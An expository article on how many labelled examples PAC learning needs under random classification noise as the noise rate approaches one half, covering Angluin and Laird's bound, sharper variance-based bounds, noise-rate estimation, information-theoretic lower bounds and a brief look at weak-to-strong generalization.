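# How many examples learning needs when random label noise nears one half

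## What is random classification noise, and what happens as it nears one half?

Random classification noise is a mathematical model of unreliable training data used in computational learning theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much data and computing time learning requires. A learning program receives examples with yes-or-no labels, and each label has the same fixed chance of being wrong, regardless of the input or errors in other labels. This chance is called the noise rate, written η (eta). Angluin and Laird (1988) proposed the model in *Learning From Noisy Examples* to study how learning algorithms can cope with incorrect data. Learning remains possible at every noise rate below one half, but the number of examples needed grows as 1/(1−2η)², which increases without limit as η approaches one half.

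### When learning counts as successful

In supervised binary classification, an unknown true rule assigns one of two labels to every possible input. A learner receives some labelled inputs and must produce a rule for labelling new ones. Angluin and Laird give the example of a customs official who wants to recognise smugglers on sight. The inputs are travellers, described by visible attributes such as hairstyle and nervousness, and the true rule separates smugglers from everyone else. During a training period, the official searches every traveller thoroughly to learn their labels. After that, the official must classify travellers by appearance alone.

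Nobody can expect the official's rule to be perfect. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, gives two reasons why. Some kinds of input are so rare that a learner would need an enormous sample to meet them all. And a learner can be unlucky, and draw a sample that looks nothing like the world it came from. The standard criterion therefore has two allowances built into it:

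- The **true error** of a rule is the probability that it disagrees with the true label on a new input. The learner should get this down to at most ε (epsilon).
- The **failure probability** δ (delta) is the allowed chance that the learner returns a rule whose true error exceeds ε.

A learner is "probably approximately correct", or PAC, if it meets both demands for every true rule in a class fixed in advance and for every probability distribution over inputs. New inputs must come from the same distribution as the training inputs. The sample complexity is the number of labelled examples that is sufficient, or necessary, for PAC learning.

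At the customs post, Angluin and Laird set ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.02. The officials want to be 98% sure that one training period produces an adequate rule, and an adequate rule is one that goes wrong on at most a fifth of travellers. (The paper glosses this as catching smugglers at least 80% of the time, which is a little loose. True error counts mistakes over all travellers. If one traveller in a hundred smuggles, a rule that waves everybody through has a true error of only 0.01.)

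The criterion goes back to Valiant's *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984), though in a somewhat different form. Valiant used a single parameter for both allowances, remarking that two would be more precise, and required that the learned rule produce no false positives. Valiant also required that learning finish in a feasible number of computational steps, and computing time has remained a concern in the field.

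### The noisy example source

So far every label has been correct. Angluin and Laird replace the reliable source of examples with a faulty one. It draws an input from the usual distribution and tosses a biased coin. With probability 1−η it reports the true label, and with probability η it reports the opposite one. The input itself is always genuine. At the customs post, an inspector sometimes overlooks a smuggler's stash, or arrests an innocent traveller because somebody else hid contraband in the luggage.

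The coin tosses are independent of one another and of the input. This matters because, if the same traveller came through many times, each search would bring a fresh toss, and a majority vote over the labels would eventually give the correct one.

*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) surveys several noise models that make learning harder than random flips do. Under Massart noise, the flip probability can vary from input to input, provided it stays below some ceiling under one half. Under malicious noise, an adversary can occasionally replace both the input and its label. With ε = 0.2, no learner can guarantee success once the adversary controls one example in six, however many examples there are. Random flips do far less damage, so the theory can cover noise rates all the way up to one half.

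### What a label is worth

Accuracy is the natural way to describe a labeller, but it is a poor measure of how much the labels are worth to a learner. A coin has an accuracy of 50% and its labels are worth nothing. A better measure comes from writing both labels as +1 or −1 and multiplying the given label by the true one. The product is +1 when the label is right and −1 when it is wrong, so its average is

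ρ = (1−η) − η = 1 − 2η.

This quantity ρ (rho) is the label correlation. It equals 1 for clean labels and 0 for pure chance.

| Noise rate η | Accuracy 1−η | Label correlation ρ | 1/ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 75% | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.40 | 60% | 0.2 | 5 |
| 0.45 | 55% | 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.49 | 51% | 0.02 | 50 |
| 0.50 | 50% | 0 | no finite value |

A drop from 55% to 51% accuracy looks minor, yet ρ falls to a fifth of what it was.

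The quantity ρ is also the fraction of the time that an equivalent labeller gives the true label, if it otherwise tosses a fair coin. The coin is right half the time, so this labeller is right with probability ρ + (1−ρ)/2 = 1−η, and a learner cannot distinguish it from the noisy source. A labeller with 51% accuracy is therefore equivalent to one that gives the true label for two examples in every hundred and guesses the other 98. If the guesses were marked, a learner could discard them and would need about 1/ρ times as many examples as with clean labels. Because they are unmarked, the number of examples needed grows faster, as 1/ρ².

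At η = 1/2, every label is the outcome of a fair coin toss and conveys no information about the true rule, as Kearns and Vazirani's textbook chapter *Learning in the Presence of Noise* notes. The data have the same distribution whichever rule is true, so neither more examples nor more computing can help.

When the noise rate η rises above one half, the labels become informative again, but they are wrong more often than right. A labeller who is wrong 70% of the time is as useful as one who is right 70% of the time, provided the learner knows to reverse the answers. The labels alone may not reveal this, because labels from the smuggler rule at a noise rate of 0.7 look exactly like labels from the opposite rule, "everyone except smugglers", at a noise rate of 0.3. Angluin and Laird point out that a learner could in principle tell the two apart when the opposite rule is not among the candidates.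 They leave this case aside and assume η is below one half, as most later work does.

In the noise-free theory, a learner counts as efficient if its running time is at most polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the problem. With noise, no learner could meet this standard for every noise rate η below one half, because any fixed number of examples becomes too small once η is close enough to one half. Angluin and Laird therefore let the polynomial also depend on 1/(1−2η_b), where η_b is an upper bound on the noise rate that the learner is given in advance. (They later show that the learner doesn't need to be given this bound.) Servedio calls some such dependence unavoidable for any algorithm.

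This definition allows a polynomial of any degree, so a learner whose requirements grow as the tenth power of 1/ρ still counts as efficient. When labels are 51% accurate, 1/ρ is 50. Its square is 2,500, while its tenth power is close to 10¹⁷. Whether learning from such labels is practical therefore depends on the exponent.

### True error is not disagreement with the labels

With noise there are two ways to score a rule, and they give very different numbers. One can compare it with the true labels, which gives its true error. Or one can compare it with the noisy labels, which gives what Diochnos calls its disagreement rate. A rule disagrees with a noisy label in two situations: the rule is wrong and the label is right, or the rule is right and the label is wrong. Adding up the probabilities gives

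disagreement rate = (1−η) × true error + η × (1 − true error) = η + (1−2η) × true error.

When η = 0.45, a perfect rule disagrees with 45% of the labels, a rule with a true error of 0.2 disagrees with 47%, and coin tossing disagrees with 50%. Noise has shrunk the gap between a perfect rule and coin tossing from 50 percentage points to five.

Under the PAC criterion, success still depends on the true error. The customs official trains on the inspectors' faulty records but succeeds only by telling real smugglers from real innocents. On fresh labels from the same noisy source, no rule can be expected to disagree less than a fraction η of the time, so when η is 0.45, a model that agrees with only 55% of the labels in a test set may be perfect. A model that matches every one of its noisy training labels has copied the flipped ones too, so the match is no evidence of a low true error.

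As long as η is below one half, 1−2η is positive, so a rule with a lower true error always has a lower disagreement rate, although the noise shrinks the differences between the rules' disagreement rates.

### Choosing a rule, and how much there is to learn

With clean labels, a learner can pick any rule that fits all the examples. With noisy labels, there may be no such rule, and in a large sample even the correct rule almost certainly won't fit every example. Noise also breaks methods that react to single examples. *Learning in the Presence of Noise* describes an algorithm for learning a list of conditions that must all hold. The algorithm starts with every possible condition and strikes out any that a positive example violates. A single negative example mislabeled as positive can therefore strike out conditions that belong to the true rule, and the algorithm never restores them.

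Angluin and Laird instead use minimum disagreement, which counts how many training labels each candidate rule contradicts and chooses a rule with the lowest count. This strategy is now called empirical risk minimization. Because noise preserves the order of the candidates, it picks a good rule if the counts are close to their long-run averages. In a small sample, however, a bad rule can happen to agree with enough flipped labels to get a lower count than the correct rule. This becomes more likely as ρ shrinks and the averages get closer together.

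The chance that some bad rule looks good by luck also rises with the number of candidates, so sample complexity depends on how rich the class of rules is. For a finite class, it depends on the logarithm of the number of rules. Suppose the customs official considers 20 yes-or-no attributes, and each rule requires some of them, forbids others and ignores the rest. That makes 3²⁰ rules, about 3.5 billion. The chance that any particular bad rule looks good by luck falls exponentially as examples accumulate, so even a class a thousand times larger needs only a modest number of extra examples.

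Many useful classes contain infinitely many rules, so counting the rules does not work for them. *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1989) measures a class by the labellings it can produce. A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling those inputs + or −, some rule in the class gives exactly that labelling. The VC dimension d is the size of the largest set the class can shatter.

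Intervals on a line are the easiest case. Each rule labels the points inside some interval + and all others −. With two points, an interval can contain both, either one alone, or neither. No interval can contain the outer two of three points without the middle one, so d = 2. Blumer and colleagues define a man of "medium build" as one who weighs between 150 and 185 pounds and is between 5'4" and 6'0" tall. On a chart of weight against height this is a rectangle, and the class of all such upright rectangles has d = 4. Flat boundaries in n dimensions have d = n+1. A finite class of N rules has d at most log₂ N, because shattering d inputs takes 2^d different rules. For the customs official's 3.5 billion rules, d is therefore at most 31. Blumer and colleagues proved that a class is learnable from clean labels, whatever the distribution of inputs, exactly when its VC dimension is finite.

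### Weak supervisors and strong students

The noisy labeller, a careless inspector in 1988, can now be another machine. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a study from the AI company OpenAI, investigated how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, using a small model to stand in for the people. They first train a small language model, the weak supervisor, on correct labels for some task. The weak supervisor then labels new examples, and a much larger model, the strong student, trains on these weak labels. Another copy of the large model trains on correct labels, and its performance serves as a ceiling.

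The measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

(student's performance − supervisor's performance) / (ceiling − supervisor's performance).

The fraction of the gap recovered is 0 if the student does no better than its supervisor and 1 if it does as well as it would with correct labels. Burns and colleagues turned 22 language datasets into binary classification tasks, on which a GPT-4 student with a supervisor at about the level of GPT-2 typically recovered around half of the gap. So a student can outperform its supervisor, as the theory of random noise would lead one to expect.

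Suppose the supervisor gets worse, until it is right 51% of the time and ρ is 0.02. If its mistakes were independent coin flips, its labels would still favour the true rule, and in principle enough of them would reveal it. But Burns and colleagues describe the errors in real weak labels as dependent on the input and much harder to deal with than uniform noise. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows that, for linear students, the supervisor's own errors do not determine how much error the student inherits. Can enough near-chance labels train a good student, and if so, how many are needed?

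## How many noisy examples did Angluin and Laird show to be enough?

For mistakes that really are independent coin flips, Angluin and Laird put a number on how many labels are enough. Take a class of N rules, one of which is the true rule. Given an upper bound η_b on the noise rate that is itself below one half, the learner draws

m ≥ 2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1−2η_b)²)

examples and applies minimum disagreement. With probability at least 1−δ, the rule it picks has a true error below ε. (Shackelford and Volper found the same theorem independently, in an unpublished manuscript of 1987.)

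The proof is short, and Diochnos gives an up-to-date version of it. It is easiest to follow next to the argument for clean labels.

### The count with clean labels

With clean labels, the learner keeps any rule that fits every example. Call a rule bad if its true error is at least ε. A bad rule agrees with a random example with probability at most 1−ε, so it survives m independent examples with probability at most (1−ε)^m, which is no more than exp(−εm). There are at most N−1 bad rules. The chance that even one of them survives is therefore less than N exp(−εm), and this falls to δ once m reaches

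(1/ε) ln(N/δ).

For a million rules, with ε and δ both set to 0.05, that comes to about 336 examples.

Clean data are cheap because a single contradiction eliminates a rule for good. Under noise, the learner can only compare counts.

### The proof with noisy labels

A rule with true error e disagrees with the noisy labels at a long-run rate of η + ρe, where ρ = 1−2η. The true rule therefore disagrees at a rate of η, and a bad rule at a rate of at least η + ρε. The gap between them is at least ρε, compared with at least ε when the labels are clean.

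The midpoint of the gap is η + ρε/2. Minimum disagreement can pick a bad rule only if the true rule's observed rate is at or above this midpoint, or some bad rule's observed rate is at or below it. In either case, an observed rate differs from its long-run value by at least ρε/2.

Hoeffding's inequality limits how often that happens. It applies to any m independent yes-or-no outcomes: the observed frequency misses the true probability by ξ or more with probability at most 2 exp(−2mξ²). Substituting ξ = ρε/2 gives

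2 exp(−mρ²ε²/2)

for each rule. The chance that at least one of N rules misses is no more than N times this, by the union bound (the probability that any of several things happens is at most the sum of their probabilities). Setting 2N exp(−mρ²ε²/2) equal to δ and solving for m gives 2 ln(2N/δ)/(ε²ρ²).

The learner doesn't know ρ, but it knows 1−2η_b, which is no larger. Substituting it for ρ can only increase m, so the guarantee still holds and the theorem follows. But a loose bound makes m much larger. If the noise rate is 0.25 and the learner knows only that it is at most 0.45, the formula gives 25 times as many examples as it would for the true rate.

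The noise enters the proof only once, when it multiplies the gap by ρ. The square comes from the ξ² in the exponent of Hoeffding's inequality. Random fluctuations in an average shrink only as 1/√m, so detecting a gap one tenth the size takes a hundred times as many examples.

The previous section's equivalent labeller, which mixes true labels with coin tosses, illustrates this. At 51% accuracy 1/ρ² is 2,500, and among 2,500 labels about 50 are genuine and 2,450 are coin tosses. On average the tosses split evenly between right and wrong, but the difference between the two counts has a standard deviation of about 50, so the genuine labels add no more to the true rule's score than luck typically adds or takes away. With four times as many labels, about 200 are genuine and the typical fluctuation is about 100. The number of genuine labels grows in proportion to m and the fluctuation grows only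 as √m, so the number of genuine labels eventually exceeds the fluctuation by a wide margin.

All of this relies on the noise rate being the same for every input. Angluin and Laird show what can go wrong otherwise with an example that has two inputs, a and b, whose true labels are both +. Input a turns up 10% of the time and b turns up 90% of the time. The labeller is wrong on 60% of the examples of a and 48% of the examples of b. The true rule therefore disagrees with 49.2% of all labels, so the overall noise rate is still below half. But a rule that wrongly labels input a as negative disagrees with only 47.2%. Here more data would make minimum disagreement more certain to choose the wrong rule.

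### What the formula gives in practice

The table applies the formula to a million rules with ε = δ = 0.05, assuming that the learner knows the noise rate exactly (η_b = η).

| Label accuracy | ρ | 1/ρ² | Examples from the 1988 formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 14,000 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 4 | 56,000 |
| 60% | 0.2 | 25 | 350,000 |
| 55% | 0.1 | 100 | 1.4 million |
| 51% | 0.02 | 2,500 | 35 million |
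| 50.1% | 0.002 | 250,000 | 3.5 billion |

Lowering label accuracy from 100% to 75% multiplies the number of examples required by four, while lowering it from 51% to 50.1% multiplies that number by a hundred.

When 55% of the labels are correct, the true rule disagrees with 45% of them in the long run, and a rule just inaccurate enough to count as bad disagrees with 45.5%. Out of 1.4 million labels, that is roughly 630,000 disagreements against 637,000. The midpoint is 3,500 disagreements from each, and chance typically moves a count by about 600. The margin is about six times the typical fluctuation, more than comparing two rules would need, because there are a million rules here and any one of them might fit the labels unusually well by chance.

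Going from a million rules to a billion raises the requirement by only about 40%, and so does making δ a thousand times smaller. Halving ρ quadruples the requirement, and according to this formula, so does halving ε.

In the top row of the table, where the labels are clean, the formula gives 14,000 examples for a problem that 336 can solve. Constants account for some of the excess, but most of it comes from the ε² in the denominator, where the clean-label bound has only ε.

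### Why 1/ε² is loose

The proof ensures that every rule's disagreement rate is accurate on its own, but the learner only needs to know which of two rules has fewer disagreements. Much of the random variation affects both counts equally. If a flipped label contradicts both the true rule and a bad one, both counts go up by one and the comparison doesn't change. The difference between the counts can change only on inputs where the rules give different answers, which is one input in twenty if the bad rule's true error is 5%.

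To put this into symbols, take a bad rule with true error e and score each example by D:

- D = +1 if the label contradicts the bad rule but not the true one. This has probability (1−η)e.
- D = −1 if the label contradicts the true rule but not the bad one. This has probability ηe.
- D = 0 otherwise.

The average of D is (1−η)e − ηe = ρe, which is the gap from before. The average of D² is e, the probability that the two rules disagree, so the variance of D is at most e. Balcan and Haghtalab (2020) use this link between variance and disagreement in *Noise in Classification* to get a smaller sample size.

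Hoeffding's inequality takes no account of variance. It allows for outcomes as spread out as their range permits. Bernstein's inequality does use the variance: when the variance is v, the chance that an average of m outcomes falls short by t is roughly exp(−mt²/2v), as long as t is small compared with v. Here t is ρe and v is at most e. The exponent becomes −mρ²e/2, with one factor of e cancelled, and the number of examples needed is of order

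ln(N/δ) / (ερ²).

The same trick doesn't remove a factor of ρ. Noise reduces the average of D from e to ρe but hardly changes its spread. The average of D² stays at e because the two rules disagree on the same inputs however many labels are flipped.

For a finite class one can also pin down the constant, using a Chernoff bound, which averages exp(−λD) over the examples and chooses the most favourable λ. The chance that a bad rule's count ends up no higher than the true rule's is at most

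[1 − e(1 − √(1−ρ²))]^m ≤ exp(−mρ²e/2).

So 2 ln(N/δ)/(ερ²) examples are enough. With clean labels, ρ is 1 and the square bracket is 1−e, so the calculation reduces to the clean-label argument and the unexplained excess in the top row disappears. For the million rules, the requirement drops from 1.4 million examples to about 67,000 at 55% accuracy, and from 35 million to about 1.7 million at 51%. The requirement still grows as 1/ρ² as the noise nears one half.

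Right after their proof, Angluin and Laird mention that Laird's 1987 doctoral dissertation contains a bound with a better dependence on ε, growing as 1/ε instead of 1/ε².

Balcan and Haghtalab's bound has only one factor of 1−2η, rather than its square, because they define ε differently. Their ε measures how much more often a rule disagrees with the noisy labels than the best rule does, and a true error of ε increases that disagreement by only (1−2η)ε. Replacing their ε with (1−2η)ε brings back the second factor. The literature uses both conventions, so comparing how two bounds depend on noise requires checking which error each one uses.

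Unlike the sharper argument, the 1988 argument still works when none of the N candidates is exactly right. Diochnos points out that noise preserves the order of the rules in this case too, so the Hoeffding argument still guarantees a rule whose true error is within ε of the best candidate's. If nothing is assumed about how good the best candidate is, the number of examples needed grows as 1/ε² even without label noise. Balcan and Haghtalab give the requirement as order d/ε², where d is the VC dimension. The saving from 1/ε² to 1/ε depends on the true rule being in the class.

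### Classes with infinitely many rules

In a 1988 book, Laird extended the bound to infinite classes of finite VC dimension d. The method uses two batches of examples. Caro (2020) restates it in *Binary Classification with Classical Instances and Quantum Labels* to turn a problem about quantum measurements into one about noisy labels.

The learner ignores the labels in the first batch. It groups together rules that give the same answers on every input in the batch and keeps one rule from each group. If the batch has m₁ inputs, there are at most about m₁^d groups, so even an infinite class is reduced to a finite list. The true rule may not be on the list, but the rule kept from its group matches it on all m₁ inputs. By the clean-label theory, a rule that matches the truth on that many random inputs very probably has a small true error.

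The learner then uses the second batch to choose from the list by minimum disagreement. Laird's bound for this batch is the logarithm of the number of groups divided by δ, multiplied by

2 / (ε(1 − exp(−½(1−2η_b)²))).

When η_b is close to one half, the exponential is close to 1 − ½(1−2η_b)², so the factor is about 4/(ε(1−2η_b)²). Noise affects only this second batch, because the labels in the first batch are not used.

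For the "medium build" rectangles (d = 4) with ε = δ = 0.05, the first batch takes about 13,000 examples, whatever the noise rate. The second takes about 330,000 at 55% accuracy and about 8 million at 51%. So an infinite class of rectangles needs about five times as many examples as the list of a million rules did under the sharper bound, mostly because of more cautious constants and the length of the list.

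The split into two batches is unnecessary. In *Randomized hypotheses and minimum disagreement hypotheses for learning with noise* (1997), Cesa-Bianchi, Fischer and colleagues generalized Laird's result to plain minimum disagreement over any class of VC dimension d. They write the noise rate as η = ½ − Δ and show that order d/(εΔ²) examples suffice, up to logarithmic factors. Since Δ is half of ρ, this is the same as order d/(ερ²).

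Massart and Nédélec (2006), in *Risk bounds for statistical learning*, worked out the logarithm for a more general kind of noise, whose rate may vary from input to input below a ceiling. Their bound concerns the average outcome over many training sets, not the outcome that a learner can be 95% sure of. Translated into true error, it says that a minimum-disagreement rule trained on n examples has an average error of at most a constant times

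(d/(nρ²)) × (1 + ln(nρ²/d)),

provided n is larger than d/ρ². (With varying noise, ρ stands for the lowest label correlation on any input.) For some classes, including flat boundaries in two or more dimensions, they prove that the logarithm has to be there.

In this expression, n and ρ appear only as nρ², which can be read as an effective sample size. In the bound, n labels with correlation ρ count as nρ² clean ones, so a million labels at 51% accuracy count as 400. The condition on n requires this effective sample size to be larger than the VC dimension. Below that point, their result gives no useful guarantee about the true error. The logarithm contains only nρ²/d, so it grows when a smaller error is required but not when noise is added. For a given error, noise therefore multiplies the number of labels needed by 1/ρ², with no extra logarithmic factor.

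### Finding a bound on the noise rate

Angluin and Laird show how a learner that doesn't know the noise rate can find a suitable η_b from the labels. The lowest long-run rate at which any hypothesis in the class disagrees with the labels is η, so the learner can use the lowest rate it observes as an estimate of η.

It is hard to decide how precise the estimate needs to be, because the bound has to fit between η and one half and the learner doesn't know how wide that gap is. A rough estimate will do if η is 0.3, but if η is 0.499, the estimate has to be accurate to within less than a tenth of a percentage point. Angluin and Laird's solution is to guess and check, with guesses of 1/4, 3/8, 7/16 and so on, each halving the remaining distance to one half.

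In round r the guess is ½ − 2^−(r+1), and the learner allows itself a tolerance of 2^−(r+2), which is half the distance from the guess to one half. It then goes through these steps:

1. Draw 2^(2r+3) ln(2^(r+1)N/δ) fresh examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, this puts every rule's observed disagreement rate within the tolerance of its long-run value, with a failure probability of at most δ/2^r.
2. Find the lowest observed rate in the class.
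3. If it is below the guess minus the tolerance, stop and use the guess as η_b. Otherwise move on to the next guess.

The allowed failure probability halves each round because the number of rounds isn't known in advance. The terms δ/2, δ/4, δ/8 and so on never add up to more than δ, however many rounds the search takes.

A guess below η cannot pass the test while the observed rates are within tolerance of the long-run rates. Every long-run rate is above such a guess, so every observed rate is above the guess minus the tolerance. Once the guess is at least two tolerances above η, the true rule's observed rate is low enough to stop the search. This happens by round 1 + ⌈log₂(1/ρ)⌉.

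For a million rules and δ = 0.05, the first five rounds look like this:

| Round | Guess for η_b | Stop if the lowest rate is below | Fresh examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 580 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.313 | 2,400 |
| 3 | 0.438 | 0.406 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 0.469 | 0.453 | 42,000 |
| 5 | 0.484 | 0.477 | 172,000 |

Suppose the noise rate is 0.45. The first three guesses are too low and should fail. The guess in round 4 is high enough, and the lowest observed rate will be near 0.45, so the search will probably stop there, after about 55,000 examples in total. If it doesn't, it should stop in round 5, after about 226,000 in total.

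Each round needs at least four times as many examples as the one before, so the last round uses most of the examples. The total is of order ρ⁻² ln(N/(ρδ)). It does not depend on ε because the learner is only measuring the noise and doesn't yet have to identify a good rule. Each round also requires finding the lowest disagreement count, which can be computationally infeasible for a large class.

The search uses few examples compared with the 1.4 million that the 1988 formula gives at this noise rate. However, the bound it returns is a little higher than the true noise rate, which adds more examples than the search itself uses. If the search stops in round 4, the learner puts η_b = 0.469 into the formula and gets 3.6 million examples. If it stops in round 5, the formula gives 14 million. Diochnos proves a limit on this excess that Angluin and Laird did not state. When the search succeeds, ½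 − η_b is at least a quarter of ½ − η, so the learner never draws more than 16 times as many examples as it would if it knew the noise rate exactly, no matter how close that rate is to one half.

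## Can any learner manage with fewer examples?

The counts so far show that minimum disagreement succeeds with 1/ρ² times as many labels as clean data would take. When the flips are independent, no method can lower that factor, for example to 1/ρ. A nearly random label carries very little information about the true rule, and even unlimited computing power can't make up for that.

### Telling two coins apart

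The smallest learning problem has one input and two candidate rules, one that labels the input + and one that labels it −. If the first rule is true, each noisy label is + with probability 1−η = ½ + ρ/2. If the second is true, that probability is ½ − ρ/2. So the learner has to work out which of two biased coins is being tossed.

A + multiplies the odds in favour of the first coin by (1+ρ)/(1−ρ), and a − divides them by the same number. On a logarithmic scale, every step has size ln((1+ρ)/(1−ρ)), or about 2ρ when ρ is small. If the first coin is the real one, steps in its favour outnumber steps against it by only a fraction ρ of the tosses, on average. The average gain per toss is therefore about ρ × 2ρ = 2ρ². Statisticians call this average the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two coins. It has one factor of ρ because each label is weak evidence, and another because the evidence favours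 the wrong coin almost as often as the right one.

At 51% accuracy, a single label changes the odds by about 4%, and the natural log of the odds in favor of the correct answer rises by an average of 0.0008 per label. Going from even odds to 19 to 1 takes a total rise of about 2.9, or roughly 3,700 labels at that rate. In general, the number of labels needed is a small multiple of 1/ρ².

Arunachalam and de Wolf (2016), in *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms*, use the same pair of coins in a proof that covers every possible method. The proof uses the overlap between the coins, which is found by multiplying the probabilities the two coins give each outcome, taking the square root, and adding the results over all outcomes. One toss has an overlap of √(1−ρ²), which is close to 1 when the coins are hard to tell apart, and m tosses have an overlap of (1−ρ²)^(m/2). No method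 can identify the coin with failure probability δ until the overlap drops to 2√(δ(1−δ)). With δ = 0.05 and 51% accuracy, that takes at least 4,150 tosses.

A majority vote needs about 6,800 tosses, and no other method can manage with fewer, because the odds depend only on how many tosses came out + and how many came out −.

### How many bits a label can carry

When there are many candidate rules, it is easier to count bits. A noisy label behaves like a telegraph line that garbles each binary digit with probability η. Information theory gives the most that such a line can carry per digit, its capacity, as 1 − H(η) bits, where

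H(η) = −η log₂ η − (1−η) log₂(1−η).

Near one half, the capacity is approximately ρ²/(2 ln 2), or 0.72ρ².

| Label accuracy | ρ | Bits per label, at most | Labels per bit, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 0.19 | 5.3 |
| 60% | 0.2 | 0.029 | 34 |
| 55% | 0.1 | 0.0072 | 138 |
| 51% | 0.02 | 0.00029 | 3,500 |
| 50.1% | 0.002 | 0.0000029 | 350,000 |

A labeller with 51% accuracy is equivalent to one that gives the true label 2% of the time and otherwise tosses a coin. If it marked which labels were coin tosses, it would transmit 0.02 bits per label on average. Without the marks, it transmits about a seventieth of that.

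Gentile and Helmbold (1998), in *Improved Lower Bounds for Learning from Noisy Examples*, turn this limit into a lower bound on sample complexity. Everything the learner finds out about the true rule has to come from the sample, so the sample must contain at least as much information as the task requires. Suppose there are N candidate rules, far enough apart that no answer is within ε of two of them. A good answer then singles out the true rule. Fano's inequality, a standard result linking the chance of a wrong guess to missing information, implies that this takes at least (1−δ) log₂(N−1) − 1 bits. Since m labels supply at most m(1−H(η)) bits,

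m ≥ [(1−δ) log₂(N−1) − 1] / (1 − H(η)).

With a million such rules and δ = 0.05, a learner needs about 18 bits of information, or about 62,000 labels if 51% of labels are correct. This bound holds even if the learner chooses which inputs are labelled.

Gentile and Helmbold's bound also holds when the learner knows the noise rate and the exact distribution of inputs and has unlimited computing time. Knowing the distribution is as good as having an endless supply of unlabelled inputs, so in the worst case unlabelled data cannot reduce the number of labelled examples needed below the bound either.

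### The general lower bound

For a million rules with ε = 0.05, the guarantee for minimum disagreement requires 1.7 million labels, 27 times the figure of 62,000. Most of that difference arises because most randomly drawn examples have inputs that don't help the learner.

Arunachalam and de Wolf give a short proof that includes this effect. Take a class that can shatter d+1 inputs. One of these inputs turns up with probability 1−4ε, and the learner already knows its label. The other d inputs share the remaining probability equally, and every combination of labels on them is possible. The argument has three steps:

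1. To get the true error down to ε, the learner must label at least three quarters of the d rare inputs correctly. With δ = 0.05, this takes about 0.18d bits.
2. Because the examples are independent, m of them give at most m times as much information as one.
3. An example concerns one of the rare inputs with probability 4ε. A clean label then supplies one bit, for an average of 4ε bits per example. With noisy labels, the same calculation gives 4ε(1−H(η)).

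Dividing the first quantity by the last gives a minimum of about d/(16ερ²) examples when the noise is near one half.

The failure probability adds a second term, which comes from the coin problem. If two rules differ on a single input that turns up with probability ε, only a fraction ε of the examples are tosses of the coin. The 4,150 tosses become 83,000 examples when ε = 0.05. Together, the two terms give the general form of the lower bound: any learner needs a number of examples of order

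(d + log(1/δ)) / (ερ²).

Laird gave a lower bound for finite classes, and, as Diochnos notes, Simon later obtained a similar one with the VC dimension in place of the logarithm of the number of rules. Simon's *General Bounds on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning Probabilistic Concepts* (1993, journal version 1996) treats a broader problem in which each input has its own probability of a + label. Its bound is of order d/(εγ²), where γ is the precision with which the learner must know those probabilities and d is a variant of the VC dimension that depends on γ. Under random classification noise, the only possible probabilities are ½ + ρ/2 and ½ − ρ/2. Telling them apart requires a precision of order ρ, so γ² becomes ρ². Aslam and Decatur (1996) proved the part of the lower bound that depends on δ. Gentile and Helmbold derive both parts from the information argument, with better constants.

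Arunachalam and de Wolf extend the bound to learners with quantum examples. A quantum example is a superposition of all inputs, each paired with its label, and the learner may measure it in any way physics allows. For some problems with a known distribution of inputs, this greatly reduces the number of examples needed. If the true rule is a linear function of n bits and the inputs are uniform, a single quantum example reveals the whole rule half the time, while an ordinary learner needs about n examples. But a PAC learner has to succeed for every distribution, and quantum examples then reduce the number needed by at most a constant factor. This is still true with label noise. Two noisy quantum examples of the same input with opposite true labels overlap by 2√(η(1−η)), which is the same √(1−ρ²) as for the coins, and the number of examples needed is again of order (d + log(1/δ))/(ερ²).

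### A thousand unrelated inputs

The bound is easiest to understand when the types of input are unrelated. Suppose travellers at the customs post come in 1,000 equally common types. Within a type, either everybody smuggles or nobody does, and the answer for one type doesn't help predict the answer for any other. The VC dimension d is then 1,000. With clean labels, one label per type would be enough to classify every traveller.

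With noisy labels, the official can take a majority vote within each type. For a class with this structure, Diochnos shows that the vote is exactly what minimum disagreement does. (The class consists of rules that depend only on how many of a list of yes-or-no attributes are present, so inputs with the same count form a group.)

If a type has received k labels, correct ones outnumber wrong ones by ρk on average. The surplus has a standard deviation of about √k. The vote is therefore right with probability of about

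Φ(ρ√k),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. At 51% accuracy this gives:

| Labels in total | Labels per type | ρ√k | Accuracy of the learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 25 | 0.1 | 54% |
| 250,000 | 250 | 0.32 | 62% |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 0.63 | 74% |
| 2.5 million | 2,500 | 1 | 84% |
| 6.8 million | 6,800 | 1.64 | 95% |
| 13.5 million | 13,500 | 2.33 | 99% |

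If a fair coin toss decides each type's true label, no learner can beat these accuracies. The labels for one type then carry no information about the other types, and the best guess for each type is the majority label among its examples.

With m labels in total, k is m/d, so the accuracy depends only on mρ²/d. The natural threshold is where this ratio equals 1, at d/ρ² labels, or 2.5 million here. Well below it, the accuracy is about ½ + 0.4√(mρ²/d), which is close to chance. A learner gets 54% right with a hundredth of the threshold number and only 62% with a tenth. The accuracy rises smoothly through the threshold. Somebody who stopped at 25,000 labels, 25 times as many as clean data would require, would see a model barely better than its labeller and might conclude that the labels were useless. But 540 times as much data from the same labeller could produce a 99% accurate model.

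The threshold also explains why Massart and Nédélec's upper bound on the true error becomes useful only once the number of examples n exceeds d/ρ². With far fewer labels, no method could guarantee a good rule for every problem of VC dimension d.

### Why some bounds contain only one factor of ρ

Massart and Nédélec also prove a lower bound. For n above d/ρ², they show that the best achievable error is of order d/(nρ), apart from a possible logarithmic factor. Solving for n seems to give a requirement that grows only as 1/ρ, but the result covers only n above d/ρ².

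However, like Balcan and Haghtalab, they measure a rule's excess disagreement with the noisy labels, which under random classification noise is only ρ times the rule's true error. When 51% of the labels are correct, even coin tossing has an excess of just 0.01.

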